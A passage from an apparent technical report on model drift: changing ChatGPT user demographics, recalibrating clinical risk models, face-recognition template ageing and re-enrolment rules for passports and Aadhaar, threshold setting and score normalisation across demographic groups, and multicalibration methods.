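ChatGPT's users have changed much faster than a hospital's patients typically do. Among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. ChatGPT use also grew especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share of use by people with feminine names kept rising.

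ChatGPT's users are also getting older, and more of them use languages other than English. The share of messages sent by people aged 35 and over was 5 percentage points higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, and the increase was more than 10 points in France and the Czech Republic, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像*, 2026). By June, most active users on consumer plans were using languages other than English, and growth was fastest in Africa and Asia (Southern, *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, 2026).

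People's requests to ChatGPT have also changed. Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1%, and coding help had fallen to 4.6%.

These figures are good evidence of composition change, but they have some limits. The age figures count messages, so older people who already used ChatGPT may simply be writing more. Inferring gender from names excludes people with ambiguous names. OpenAI's analysis for early 2026 also excludes business and education accounts and Codex, its coding product. If the other figures exclude Codex too, some of the fall in coding help may come from programmers who switched to it.

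The usage figures do not measure answer quality, so they cannot show whether newcomers who write in less common languages or dialects, or who have less schooling, get worse answers than the early users did. The autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because it tested much simpler models than a chatbot.

Even if every answer had a quality score, frequent model replacement would make it hard to see the effect of changes in the mix of requests. Suppose an old model gives bad answers to 4% of English requests and 10% of others, and 40% of requests are not in English, so 6.4% of all answers are bad. The company then introduces a model that gives bad answers to 2% of English requests and 7% of others, while the non-English share rises to 60%. The overall rate falls to 5.0%, although with the old model it would have risen to 7.6%. Non-English requests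 go from being 2.5 times as likely as English ones to get a bad answer to 3.5 times as likely.

New products can also change the mix directly. IT之家 reports that messages with images or other media have grown to 7.8% of the total since OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. To separate these effects, a tester would have to ask the old and new models the same questions in each language and dialect, and have fluent speakers grade the answers. Keeping the old model available would give these tests a stable baseline, as running fixed algorithms does for NIST's face recognition tests.

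### Where the comparison with template ageing fails

A recognition system compares a person today with a stored sample from years ago. A clinical risk model usually has no personal reference of this kind. Every time it runs, it reads the patient's current age and recent test results. The CAN model, for example, uses the latest blood tests and vital signs from the past year. What goes out of date is the relation between those facts and the outcome, which the model applies to everyone. Re-enrolling one patient would therefore achieve nothing. (A chatbot that saves notes about its users comes closer to a recognition system, since a note about someone's job or medication can become outdated.)

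Unlike a traveller's identity, the correct risk estimate for a patient can also change. If a patient had a 5% risk of dying from heart surgery in 2001, a similar patient might have had a much lower risk in 2011. The model's old prediction could have been correct in 2001, but better records would not make it correct ten years later.

Errors also take longer to detect. A traveller knows within seconds that the gate has rejected her, while the CAN score's accuracy is unknown for 90 days. With a chatbot, the outcome may never be recorded, because someone who follows bad advice may not realise it was bad or may just stop using the service.

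Some methods avoid the wait by looking only at inputs and predictions. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can measure how much patient data differ between two months, on a scale from 0 to 1. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the shares of particular subgroups. In one test on old breast cancer records, a model's average predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. A change in how many cases had a particular cell feature explained nearly all of the difference. But a change in patients or predictions doesn't prove that errors have increased. If a smaller share of the later cases really was malignant, the predictions should have fallen.

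A clinical model's prediction can change the outcome it predicts, whereas a gate's decision does not alter who the traveller is. This difference is the hardest to deal with. Hospitals give extra care to patients whom their models flag, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that effective care will prevent some of the predicted events and make the model look wrong, since nobody can observe what would have happened without that care.

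Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of readmission, and nurses' home visits halve that risk. Then 100 patients return instead of 200, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model to 10% and offers visits only to patients above 15%, the visits will stop and readmissions will rise to 200.

The same effect can distort comparisons between groups. If the nurses reach patients in the city but not in remote villages, the model will look well calibrated for the villagers and badly calibrated for the city patients, even though only the city patients benefit from the model. To interpret the difference, the hospital needs to record who received a visit as well as who was readmitted.

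## Re-enrolment, template updates and software replacement

An agency whose templates are going out of date can call people back for a new photograph, let the system save new samples as people use it, or keep the old photographs and replace the software that compares them. These remedies update different parts of the system and burden different people.

### Renewal rules for passports and Aadhaar

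US and British passports last ten years for people who are 16 or older when they apply, and five years for those who are younger. An electronic gate compares the traveller with the photograph on the passport's chip, so each renewal is also a re-enrolment. The shorter period for children makes sense because their faces change faster.

Aadhaar, India's national identity number, gives access to many public services and has specific rules for children's biometrics. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the scheme. Under its *Aadhaar (Enrolment and Update) Regulations* (2016), people aged five or over enrol with a face image, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. For younger children, UIDAI takes only a photograph and checks a parent's or guardian's biometrics, because fingerprints and irises are not mature before five, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI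 Waives Charges for Aadhaar Biometric Updates for Children Aged 7–15* (2025). Children must then update their biometrics at 5 and 15.

The update at age 5 is mostly a first enrolment, since the child has no earlier fingerprints or iris scans to replace. According to UIDAI's *When Mandatory Biometric Update is to be conducted?*, the agency treats it much like a new application and searches for duplicates, but the child keeps the same number. Only the update at age 15 replaces a full set of templates.

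Adults have no such deadline. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) noted that the law lets UIDAI require biometric updates from anyone, but that the regulations cover only children's updates. The regulations also provide for an update every ten years, but only of documents that prove identity and address. Someone who updates at 15 could therefore still have the same fingerprint, iris and face templates at 60.

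### Fixed, age-dependent and triggered renewal

A fixed interval is easy to announce and enforce, and ten years is a reasonable choice for adults who use one-to-one checks. In the mugshot studies by Deb and colleagues, 99% of adults stayed above a fairly lenient threshold for 8.5 to 10.5 years. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* recommends re-enrolment every 5 to 10 years. Its measurements give little reason to choose five years over ten, because at the median rate of 1.36 bits per decade, a 64-bit template would change by less than one bit in the extra five years. The paper notes that its straight-line model may miss faster change in adolescence or late in life.

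A fixed renewal interval fails for adolescents. In Grother's results, trueface_000 missed men of about 29 in 56.5% of searches if their photograph was taken at age 13 to 15, but in 17.2% if it was taken at age 19 to 21. For men who enrolled at 31 to 45, using a photograph taken 10 years before the search instead of 15 reduced misses by only about 3 percentage points. The photographs came from different people and perhaps different cameras, but the contrast is large enough to justify an extra renewal at about 20.

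Neither passport rules nor Aadhaar's guarantee an update in the late teens or early twenties. A passport issued at 15 expires at 20, but one issued at 16 lasts until 26, and Aadhaar's last compulsory update is at 15. The gap matters less at a passport gate because the gate makes only one comparison and can use a much looser threshold than a search of 1.6 million people. Aadhaar can also fall back on fingerprints and irises. The ten years between its two compulsory updates look acceptable for irises, since false rejections in the Potsdam children's study stayed below 0.4% at the latest intervals. An update schedule therefore has to suit the body part as well as the age group.

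People could instead be invited to renew when their own scores start to fall. This would spare those whose templates still work, but a single score is too noisy to rely on. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a traveller's scores vary around a mean of 7 with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that invites her whenever she scores below 6 will be triggered by 16% of her attempts, although her template is fine. If the rule uses the average of five independent attempts, the figure falls to 1.3%. The averaged rule will still flag 87% of people whose mean has fallen to 5.5, when about 7% of their attempts fail.

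The agency would have to include failed attempts in the average, or it would miss the people who most need renewal. Before inviting everyone whose scores fell in a given month, it would also have to check whether a new camera had caused the drop. Even then, someone who travels once a year would take five years to supply five scores, and the agency would get no warning about a boy who enrols at 14 and next appears at 24. In a search gallery, a person whom the software never finds has no match scores to track.

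A sensible policy would combine an age-based schedule with earlier invitations for people whose scores decline. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* leaves a comparison of calendar-based and triggered renewal to future work, so the case for combining them rests on the measured ageing rates and calculations like the one above.

### Who pays for renewal

The fee is often the smallest burden of an update. Aadhaar updates were normally free at ages 5 to 7 and 15 to 17 and cost 125 rupees (less than $2) at other ages. In October 2025 the government waived the fee for a year for children aged 7 to 15, which it expected to benefit about 60 million children. It has since extended the waiver to 30 September 2027, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

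Free Press Journal's *Free Aadhaar Biometric Update For Children Available Till September 30* explains that parents must take the child and the required documents to an Aadhaar centre. Even when the update is free, a parent can lose a day's wages making the trip. In September 2025, about 170 million Aadhaar numbers had an overdue or pending compulsory update, according to the Government of Goa's *UIDAI Calls on Schools for Timely Aadhaar Mandatory Biometric Updates* (2025).

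UIDAI responded by offering updates in schools. By August 2026 the campaign had completed more than 20 million updates and covered over 156,000 schools, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI completes over 2 crore biometric updates for schoolchildren under Aadhaar drive* (2026). That is probably fewer than the number of Indian children who turn 5 or 15 in a year. Amar Ujala reported in October that about 25 million children in Uttar Pradesh alone still needed an update. School camps are also least likely to reach children who have left school.

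The penalty for missing an update can be worse than the errors the update would prevent. UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Enrolment and Update) (Ninth Amendment) Regulations, 2022* (2022) require the agency to deactivate a child's number if the child does not update within two years of turning 5 or 15. In a statement about the first update, UIDAI (2025) says only that the number "may be deactivated". Judging by the Potsdam study, an old iris template might fail a few times in a thousand attempts, whereas a deactivated number fails every time.

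Some people who travel to re-enrol still cannot give a usable sample. The regulations allow people who cannot give fingerprints to enrol with their irises, and require a special procedure for those who can give neither. Without such exceptions, more frequent renewal would exclude more people with worn fingers. Before replacing an older person's template, the agency should take two new samples and compare them. If the new samples match each other as poorly as they match the old template, the person needs a different finger or another biometric, and repeated renewal will waste their time.

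Renewal by post or online saves applicants a trip but makes fraud easier. Grother describes morphing, in which an applicant submits a single image that blends two people's faces so that both can use the resulting passport. Detection software works on a wider range of morphs when it can compare the suspect image with a live photograph, but this requires the applicant to appear in person.

### How automatic updates work

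A system can also collect newer samples from the attempts people make anyway. Akhtar, Rattani and Foresti (2014), in *Temporal Analysis of Adaptive Face Recognition*, describe the most common method, called self-training:

1. The software compares a new probe with the person's stored samples.
2. It decides whether the match is confident enough to justify an update.
3. If so, it adds the probe to the stored samples or replaces them with it.
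4. It compares the next probe with the updated record.

The researchers tested updating with VeriLook, a commercial face recognition program, on two public collections. FG-NET contained 82 people photographed at ages from 0 to 69, with 6 to 18 pictures of each. A subset of MORPH contained 631 people aged 15 to 68, with about three pictures of each. Each person's earliest picture served as the first template. The researchers then tested the software on the later pictures in order of age, considering each picture for a template update after testing it.

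The table gives the share of searches in which the software ranked the right person first, at a threshold with a false acceptance rate of 1%.

| Update method | FG-NET | MORPH |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 12.8% | 66.6% |
| Software labels new pictures and adds them | 29.7% | 82.6% |
| Human labels new pictures, which replace old ones | 68.7% | 82.5% |
| Human labels new pictures and adds them | 70.1% | 88.8% |

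When a human confirmed who was in each picture, adding pictures raised accuracy by 57 percentage points on FG-NET and 22 points on MORPH. When the software made that decision, it achieved 72% of the gain on MORPH but only 30% on FG-NET, where adding pictures had helped more. This is probably because FG-NET follows people through childhood, when faces change so much that the software often cannot confirm the new pictures.

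The software is now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The test also favours updating, because a system that updates after every picture usually compares the next one with a fairly recent picture. Akhtar and colleagues warn that updating works only if a new sample arrives before the last one is out of date. They do not report how often a picture of the wrong person was added to a record.

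### The trade-off in choosing what to accept

An example with invented numbers can illustrate why the result on FG-NET was weak. Suppose a gate accepts scores of at least 4 but updates a template only when the score is at least 6, and each person's scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Person's mean score | Attempts accepted at the gate | Attempts that update the template |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 84% |
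| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |

People who least need a new template get one on most visits, while people the gate rejects half the time almost never get one. Frequent travellers may avoid this problem, because frequent small updates can keep up with a slowly changing face. The boy who returns after ten years has had no updates in that time.

Lowering the update threshold to 4 would let the person in the last row update on half of all attempts, but it would also let more strangers' samples into the stored records. If one group's false match rate is seven times another's, as in the earlier example, its records will take in wrong samples seven times as often for the same number of impostor attempts. The group with more false matches would therefore end up with worse stored records.

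If a face recognition system mistakenly updates a user's template with a stranger's sample, it will then accept the stranger almost every time, because it is comparing the stranger with their own face. If the wrong sample replaced the old template, the real user will be locked out and will probably complain. If the system added it to the old samples, both people will get in, and the error may go unnoticed for years.

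Adding samples can also raise the false match rate (FMR), even when they are all correct. If the system keeps ten samples per person and uses the best score, an impostor has ten chances to match. The FMR could rise almost tenfold, though by less if the samples are very similar. The agency would then need a stricter threshold, which would reduce the benefit of the added samples.

Automatic updates are riskier in searches than in one-to-one checks. Suppose a gate handles a million attempts a year, 1% of them by impostors, and has an FMR of 1 in 32,000. It would accept an impostor about once every three years. Now suppose an agency makes a million searches a year for people outside its gallery, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%. About 3,000 of those searches would return a false candidate. If the agency automatically saved those probes to the candidates' records, it would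 contaminate up to 3,000 records a year.

A low-scoring sample can be safe to use for a template update if separate evidence confirms the person's identity. If the gate rejects a traveller and an officer then confirms her identity from her passport and other records, the agency can save that day's photograph as her new template. Akhtar and colleagues also mention co-training, in which two kinds of biometrics update each other. A strong iris match, for example, could confirm a face picture that matched badly. In either case, the agency should keep the original photograph and record the reason for each update, so that it can undo a mistake.

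### New software on old photographs

Replacing the software requires no action from the people enrolled, and it can make old photographs usable for longer, as it did with the Florida mugshots. Grother's two pictures of John Lennon show the same effect. The FMR in the table is the share of comparisons between strangers that would score at least as high as those two pictures.

| Algorithm | Year | Score | FMR at that score | Result |
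|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent A20A | 2014 | 2,521 | 48% | Failed |
| NEC E20A | 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | Failed |
| Idemia 011 | 2024 | 6,803.72 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision 020 | 2025 | 0.4118 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |

The older Cogent algorithm scored the two pictures no higher than a typical pair of strangers. Both recent algorithms gave scores that strangers almost never reach. But this is only one pair, and the man is so widely photographed that developers may have used his face for training. NIST's long-running tests are better evidence. Grother finds "broad durable gains" in them, lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk, and advises agencies to plan for upgrades in their contracts.

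The scores in the table also show why an agency cannot keep its old threshold when it changes algorithms. NEC's failed match has a higher score than Paravision's strong one. An agency that switched from NEC's algorithm to Paravision's and kept a threshold of 0.6 would reject this pair, along with many other genuine matches. It has to choose the new threshold based on the resulting error rates.

An agency also cannot keep the old templates when it replaces the software, because the same position in another network's list of numbers means something different. The new software has to process every stored photograph again. If the agency kept only the templates and deleted the photographs, perhaps to protect privacy, it would have to call everyone back to be photographed again.

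Computing time is rarely the obstacle to re-enrolment. If the software needs half a second per picture on one processor, 100 processors could re-enrol a gallery of 19 million pictures, the size of the one that British police search, in about 26 hours. Poor pictures are a harder problem. In one of Grother's examples, a face image of just 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score when compared with an image of a different person. The agency should check the quality of old pictures before adding them to the new gallery.

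Template age is counted from the date of the photograph, so a template that the agency creates in 2026 from a 2012 photograph is already 14 years old. If the database records only the template's creation date, the whole gallery will appear new on the day of the upgrade, and monitoring by template age will become useless.

The agency must also test each group again, even if the new software is more accurate overall. Group differences vary widely between algorithms, so the old software's results do not apply to the new software, and a steady average could again hide a group whose false matches had multiplied. These differences can persist for years after an upgrade. The British police database received a much more accurate update in 2021, but large group differences remained, and the replacement has been delayed.

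### Matching the repair to the fault

An agency can find out which repair it needs by testing old and new templates with both old and new software, using the same people and the same new probes. In this invented example, the cells give the false non-match rate (FNMR) for people who enrolled at 14 and are now 24.

| | Template from age 14 | Template from last month |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 30% | 3% |
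| New software | 8% | 2% |

Re-enrolment would prevent 27 rejections per 100 attempts with the old software, but only 6 after an upgrade. If the agency can afford both, it should usually upgrade first and then see who still needs a new template, because re-enrolment takes up the public's time. If the figure in the bottom right were 20%, neither remedy would be enough, and the agency would next look at the camera or at how well the software handles that age group.

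Retraining on new data is a different repair because it changes the model for everyone, and few agencies can retrain commercial recognition software themselves. Evidence for retraining would need to show that a group has high error rates even with new templates and good pictures, and that a retrained model makes fewer errors on people from that group who were not in the training data. Hossain and colleagues' attempt with toddlers had the right design but tested only six children.

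The same distinctions apply outside biometrics. If a chatbot has saved a note about a user's old medication, correcting the note is equivalent to re-enrolment. A new model that reads the uncorrected note may repeat the mistake. EuroSCORE needed newer training data or recalibration, because its patients' records were up to date but the model was not. At the two hospitals that counted emergency visits differently, the count needed correcting, and new training data would have been the wrong repair.

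## Resetting thresholds and recalibrating by group

An operator can also adjust how it uses the model's output without changing the model or the templates. For example, an agency can move a recognition system's threshold, and a hospital can rescale a model's predicted risks. Both repairs take little effort, but either can improve average performance and still leave a small group badly served.

### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

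To set a threshold, a tester compares many pairs of different people and sorts the scores. With a million comparisons and a target false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. According to Grother and colleagues, typical targets for access control range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Strict targets for the false match rate need a lot of data. At a target of 1 in 100,000, a million comparisons produce only about ten false matches, so the true rate could be half the target or almost twice it. A group that supplies 2% of those comparisons would produce 0.2 false matches on average, far too few to measure the group's rate.

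The result also depends on whom the tester compares. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which false matches were about 100 times as common between strangers of the same age, sex and race as between strangers paired at random. A target false match rate therefore means little unless the tester describes the test population and how they chose the pairs.

In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024) set thresholds for a false match rate of 0.1% on a collection of mostly white faces. With the weakest of their five networks, the threshold rejected 6.2% of genuine pairs. When they gave four ethnic groups equal numbers of impostor pairs, the threshold for the same false match rate rejected 11.4%, probably because impostor pairs in the smaller groups scored higher and the threshold had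 to be stricter once those groups counted for more.

The same thing happens in reverse when a system keeps its threshold and its users change. In an example from Grother and colleagues, a threshold gives group X the target FMR of 1 in 5,000, but group Y's rate is five times as high. The overall FMR is about 1 in 3,600 if Y accounts for 10% of impostor attempts, and about 1 in 1,700 if Y's share grows to half. Real differences between groups can be larger. Grother reports that, at one fixed threshold, FMRs for men aged 20 to 35 range from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born.

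### Raising the threshold for everyone

The operator could raise the threshold until group Y meets the target. Group X would then have fewer false matches than the policy allows, and both groups would have more rejections.

Most of that harm falls on people with old templates. In the earlier invented example, impostor scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Suppose same-person scores average 7 with a new template and 5 with an old one.

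| | Threshold 4 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FMR, group A | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
| FMR, group B | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 32,000 |
| FNMR, new templates | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| FNMR, old templates | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The higher threshold adds about 5 rejections per 1,000 attempts for people with new templates and 150 for people with old ones. If an agency re-enrolled the people with old templates first, raising the threshold would add far fewer rejections for them.

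Some operators will decide that the drawbacks of a higher threshold are too great, as British police chiefs did when they reversed theirs after a month. Grother and colleagues suggest that an operator might tolerate a high FMR for a group that rarely uses the system, such as elderly people at a gym or nightclub. An operator who makes that exception should review it regularly, because the group may grow as existing members age.

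### Separate thresholds and score normalisation

With group-specific thresholds, the agency in the example would keep 4 for group A and use 4.5 for group B. Both groups would then have an FMR of 1 in 32,000, but their FNMRs with old templates would no longer be equal. A's would stay at 15.9%, while B's would rise to 30.9%.

Score normalisation reaches the same decisions by changing the scores instead of the threshold. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of impostor scores in group *g*, the normalised score is

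*s*′ = (*s* − μᵍ) / σᵍ.

A score of 4.2 in group B becomes 3.7, which fails a common threshold of 4. In a one-to-one check, this adjustment has the same effect as applying a threshold of μ + 4σ, or 4.5, to B's original scores. In a search, it can also reorder the candidates, because a candidate from B who scored 4.3 now ranks below a candidate from A who scored 4.0.

The formula equalises false match rates only if the groups' score distributions have the same shape far out in the tail, where the threshold lies. An agency with enough data can avoid that assumption by setting each group's threshold directly from that group's highest impostor scores.

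Linghu and colleagues tested several kinds of normalisation. The simplest used the formula above, with μ and σ from pairs of strangers in a separate set of labelled photographs. Another was Platt scaling, which also uses same-person scores and fits a logistic curve for each group:

*s*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*s* − β)).

A third method subtracts the share of strangers' scores above *s* from the share of same-person scores below *s*. All three methods need a group label for the enrolled person but not for the probe.

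They also tested an older method that needs no labels. The method, described in *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020), sorts faces into clusters of similar-looking people and adjusts each score using the clusters' own thresholds.

Linghu and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. They did this for the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR), then combined the two ratios. A result of 1 means the groups have equal rates. The table counts the networks for which each method brought the result closer to 1.

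| Method | Sex (5 networks) | Ethnicity (5 networks) | Ethnicity, second collection (4 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' scores only | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Platt scaling | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Difference of shares | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters without labels | 2 | 3 | 0 |

On the second collection, using only strangers' scores reduced the measure from 4.38 to 2.07 for one network, while the difference of shares raised it from 2.32 to 6.74 for another. The difference of shares made all four networks less fair on this collection and cut one network's share of accepted genuine pairs from 89.7% to 86.8%. These results contradict Linghu and colleagues' conclusion that all their techniques improve fairness without making recognition less accurate.

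Normalising with strangers' scores, the most reliable method, narrowed the gaps between groups in false matches but widened them in false rejections. The combined measure can hide this widening.

### People of mixed or unknown group

Linghu and colleagues removed fewer than 30 people whose ethnicity was hard to determine. A border agency can't exclude such people, so it needs a rule for those of mixed origin and those who decline to state their origin. Applying the strictest threshold would keep impostors out but reject these people more often. The ordinary threshold would leave any excess of false matches in place. Setting thresholds by cluster doesn't require ethnicity labels, but the results above give little reason to trust this approach yet.

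Wrong labels cause the same errors as wrong thresholds. If the agency records a member of group B as belonging to A, that person's template has an FMR of 1 in 4,300 again. The correct age label changes over time. The system should calculate it from the date of birth and the dates of both photographs, because false matches depend on the ages shown in them.

People also belong to several groups at once, and in practice many of NIST's 50 combinations of region, age and sex would have too few members for a reliable threshold. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) offers an efficient way to choose such adjustments when groups overlap, but the method starts from a model whose probabilities are already accurate within those groups.

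### Arguments about separate thresholds

The moral case for separate thresholds is that a single threshold already treats people differently. If it exposes Black women to ten times as many false accusations as white men, those women gain little from having the same threshold as everyone else. Separate thresholds can give everyone similar protection without adding rejections in groups that had few false matches.

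Opponents object to officials classifying people by race and then applying stricter rules to some of them. A genuine traveller from group B is turned away with a score that would have admitted someone from group A, because of a weakness in the software. The adjustment may also relieve the developer of pressure to fix that weakness.

Laws differ in how they treat these arguments. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't govern border gates, but it shows that group cutoffs may be unlawful even when well intended. The EU's data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, so even collecting the labels needs a legal basis. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way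 to achieve a legitimate aim, but provides no such general defence for race or sex. Age-specific thresholds may therefore be easier to defend there.

Grother and colleagues also object on security grounds that a black market might develop in some countries' passports if criminals learned that those passports used low thresholds. The objection is weaker against thresholds that do equalise false match rates, because an impostor of the same age, sex and origin as the passport's owner would have the same chance of a false match whichever country issued it. It is serious if the thresholds are badly set or an impostor can alter the group label.

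Another remedy is to require both the face and the iris to match. Grother and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which false iris matches were no more common among people of the same sex, age and race than among others. Requiring both would reduce false matches without group labels, but the agency would have to collect iris images from everyone, and a person could be rejected if either comparison failed. Software whose error rates differ less between groups would avoid the dispute, which is a good reason to look for it before adopting separate thresholds.

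### Adjusting predicted risks

A hospital can correct a risk model's probabilities in a similar way. The usual formulas use the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. An adjustment of the intercept alone is

logit(*p*′) = *a* + logit(*p*),

where *p* is the old prediction and *p*′ the new one. It multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount and suits a model whose risks are all too high or all too low. An adjustment of the intercept and slope is

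logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* logit(*p*).

A slope *b* below 1 brings predictions closer together, which helps when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The hospital estimates *a* and *b* by fitting a logistic regression to recent patients' predictions and outcomes. This is Platt scaling again, applied to predicted risks.

| Original prediction | Intercept only: *a* = −0.69 | Intercept and slope: *a* = −0.55, *b* = 0.75 |
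|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% | 30% |

If *b* is positive, neither formula changes the order of the patients, so neither can improve the c-statistic. The hospital has to refit the model when the order is wrong, for example because a new treatment has made kidney disease less dangerous relative to frailty. One warning sign is that outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk clearly differ by a characteristic the model uses. Refitting needs more data because a regression with 37 risk factors has at least 38 numbers to estimate, instead of one or two.

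### How a pooled adjustment fails

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every patient. The observed risk is 10% for nine-tenths of the patients and 20% for the rest, so the average is 11%. An intercept adjustment of about 0.11 moves every prediction to 11%, which matches the observed average.

| | Observed risk | Before | After pooled adjustment | After adjustment by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
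| Large group (90%) | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Small group (10%) | 20% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| Everyone | 11% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

The small group's prediction is still nine points too low, and the large group's prediction, which was correct, is now one point too high. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 15%, the pooled adjustment doesn't change treatment for the small group. Adjusting the slope as well wouldn't help, because everyone has the same prediction and the formula would still adjust both groups by the same amount.

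A separate intercept for the small group, about 0.81, corrects its predictions. To estimate a 20% risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital needs outcomes for about 250 patients from that group, or about 2,500 if it samples from all patients.

### Multicalibration

Adjusting each group separately gets harder when groups overlap. A correction for women changes the predictions for women over 75, and a later correction for everyone over 75 changes them again. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a definition and an algorithm for this problem.

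A model is multicalibrated if its predictions are accurate within every group on a chosen list, at every level of predicted risk. In its simplest form, the condition is

|E[*Y* − *f*(*X*) | *X* in group *S*, *f*(*X*) = *v*]| ≤ α

for every listed group *S* and every prediction *v*. *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, *f*(*X*) is the predicted risk, and α is the largest acceptable error. Ordinary calibration requires this only for the population as a whole.

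The algorithm looks for a group and a level of predicted risk where the average prediction is wrong by more than α. It shifts those predictions by the size of the error and repeats this until it finds no more errors that large. In the next example, the four sets of patients are equally large and the listed groups are men, women, under-75s and over-75s.

| Patients | Observed risk | Start | After correcting women at 10% | After correcting over-75s at 15% | After correcting women at 15% |
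|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 75 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Men over 75 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Women under 75 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Women over 75 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The correction for women makes predictions for younger women worse, and a later step reverses this. In this case, the algorithm also finds the right answer for older women, although they were not a listed group.

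That doesn't always happen. Suppose the model again predicts 10% for everyone, but the observed risks are 15% for younger men and older women and 5% for older men and younger women. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, and men, women, under-75s and over-75s all have an average risk of 10%. The algorithm therefore makes no changes, even though every patient's prediction is five points off.

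The process must end because every correction reduces the model's mean squared error. If a correction moves the predictions of a fraction *m* of the population by δ, the error falls by *m*δ². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(*m*δ²) corrections of that size.

### How much data it needs

The argument above assumes that the true average outcomes are known. With a limited sample, the algorithm may correct an apparent error that is due to chance. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) says the 2018 algorithm typically needs a sample size proportional to 1/(α⁴λ^1.5), where α is the acceptable error and λ is the width of the bands into which the algorithm sorts predictions. For a given λ, halving the acceptable error therefore takes 16 times as much data.

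Newer methods need less. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves that a sample of the order of

ε^−(*k*+2) + ε^−2 log(number of groups)

is enough for an error of ε, where *k* is 1 for a single predicted risk. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples the part that depends on the number of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower limit that applies to any algorithm, even when there are few groups, so better methods can't remove the need for data altogether.

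These results can make small groups look easier to protect than they are, because many definitions multiply a group's error by its share of the population. After the pooled adjustment, the small group's nine-point error counts as 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points. The large group's one-point error also counts as 0.9 points (0.9 × 1), so both would fall within a one-point tolerance.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by dividing each weighted error by a scale that is smaller for smaller groups, √E[*h* *f*(1 − *f*)], where *h* is 1 for group members and 0 for everyone else. This gives 0.091 for the small group and 0.030 for the large one, so the small group now counts as three times worse.

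Outcomes may also be missing or unreliable. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses imperfect labels to estimate and correct calibration errors. In its simulated data, quadrupling the sample halved the error of those estimates, but the researchers knew exactly how the imperfect labels arose. A hospital that relies on billing codes would first have to work out how often the codes are wrong and whether errors are more common in some groups.

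### Tests of multicalibration

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and found that models with good overall calibration often needed no further correction. On a US medical survey, a simple neural network had a calibration error of 0.086 in its worst group. The 2018 multicalibration algorithm raised this to 0.104 and cut accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. It did help a badly calibrated model, reducing the worst group's error from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, an ordinary method that fits one rising step function to everyone's predictions, came close, at 0.122.

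The gains were larger for images and text. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02 for one image model. For a model that detected toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

Tests since 2025 also give mixed results for the simple methods. On US census data, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that isotonic regression reduced a model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.41. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that further processing usually helped, though some models had little to correct.

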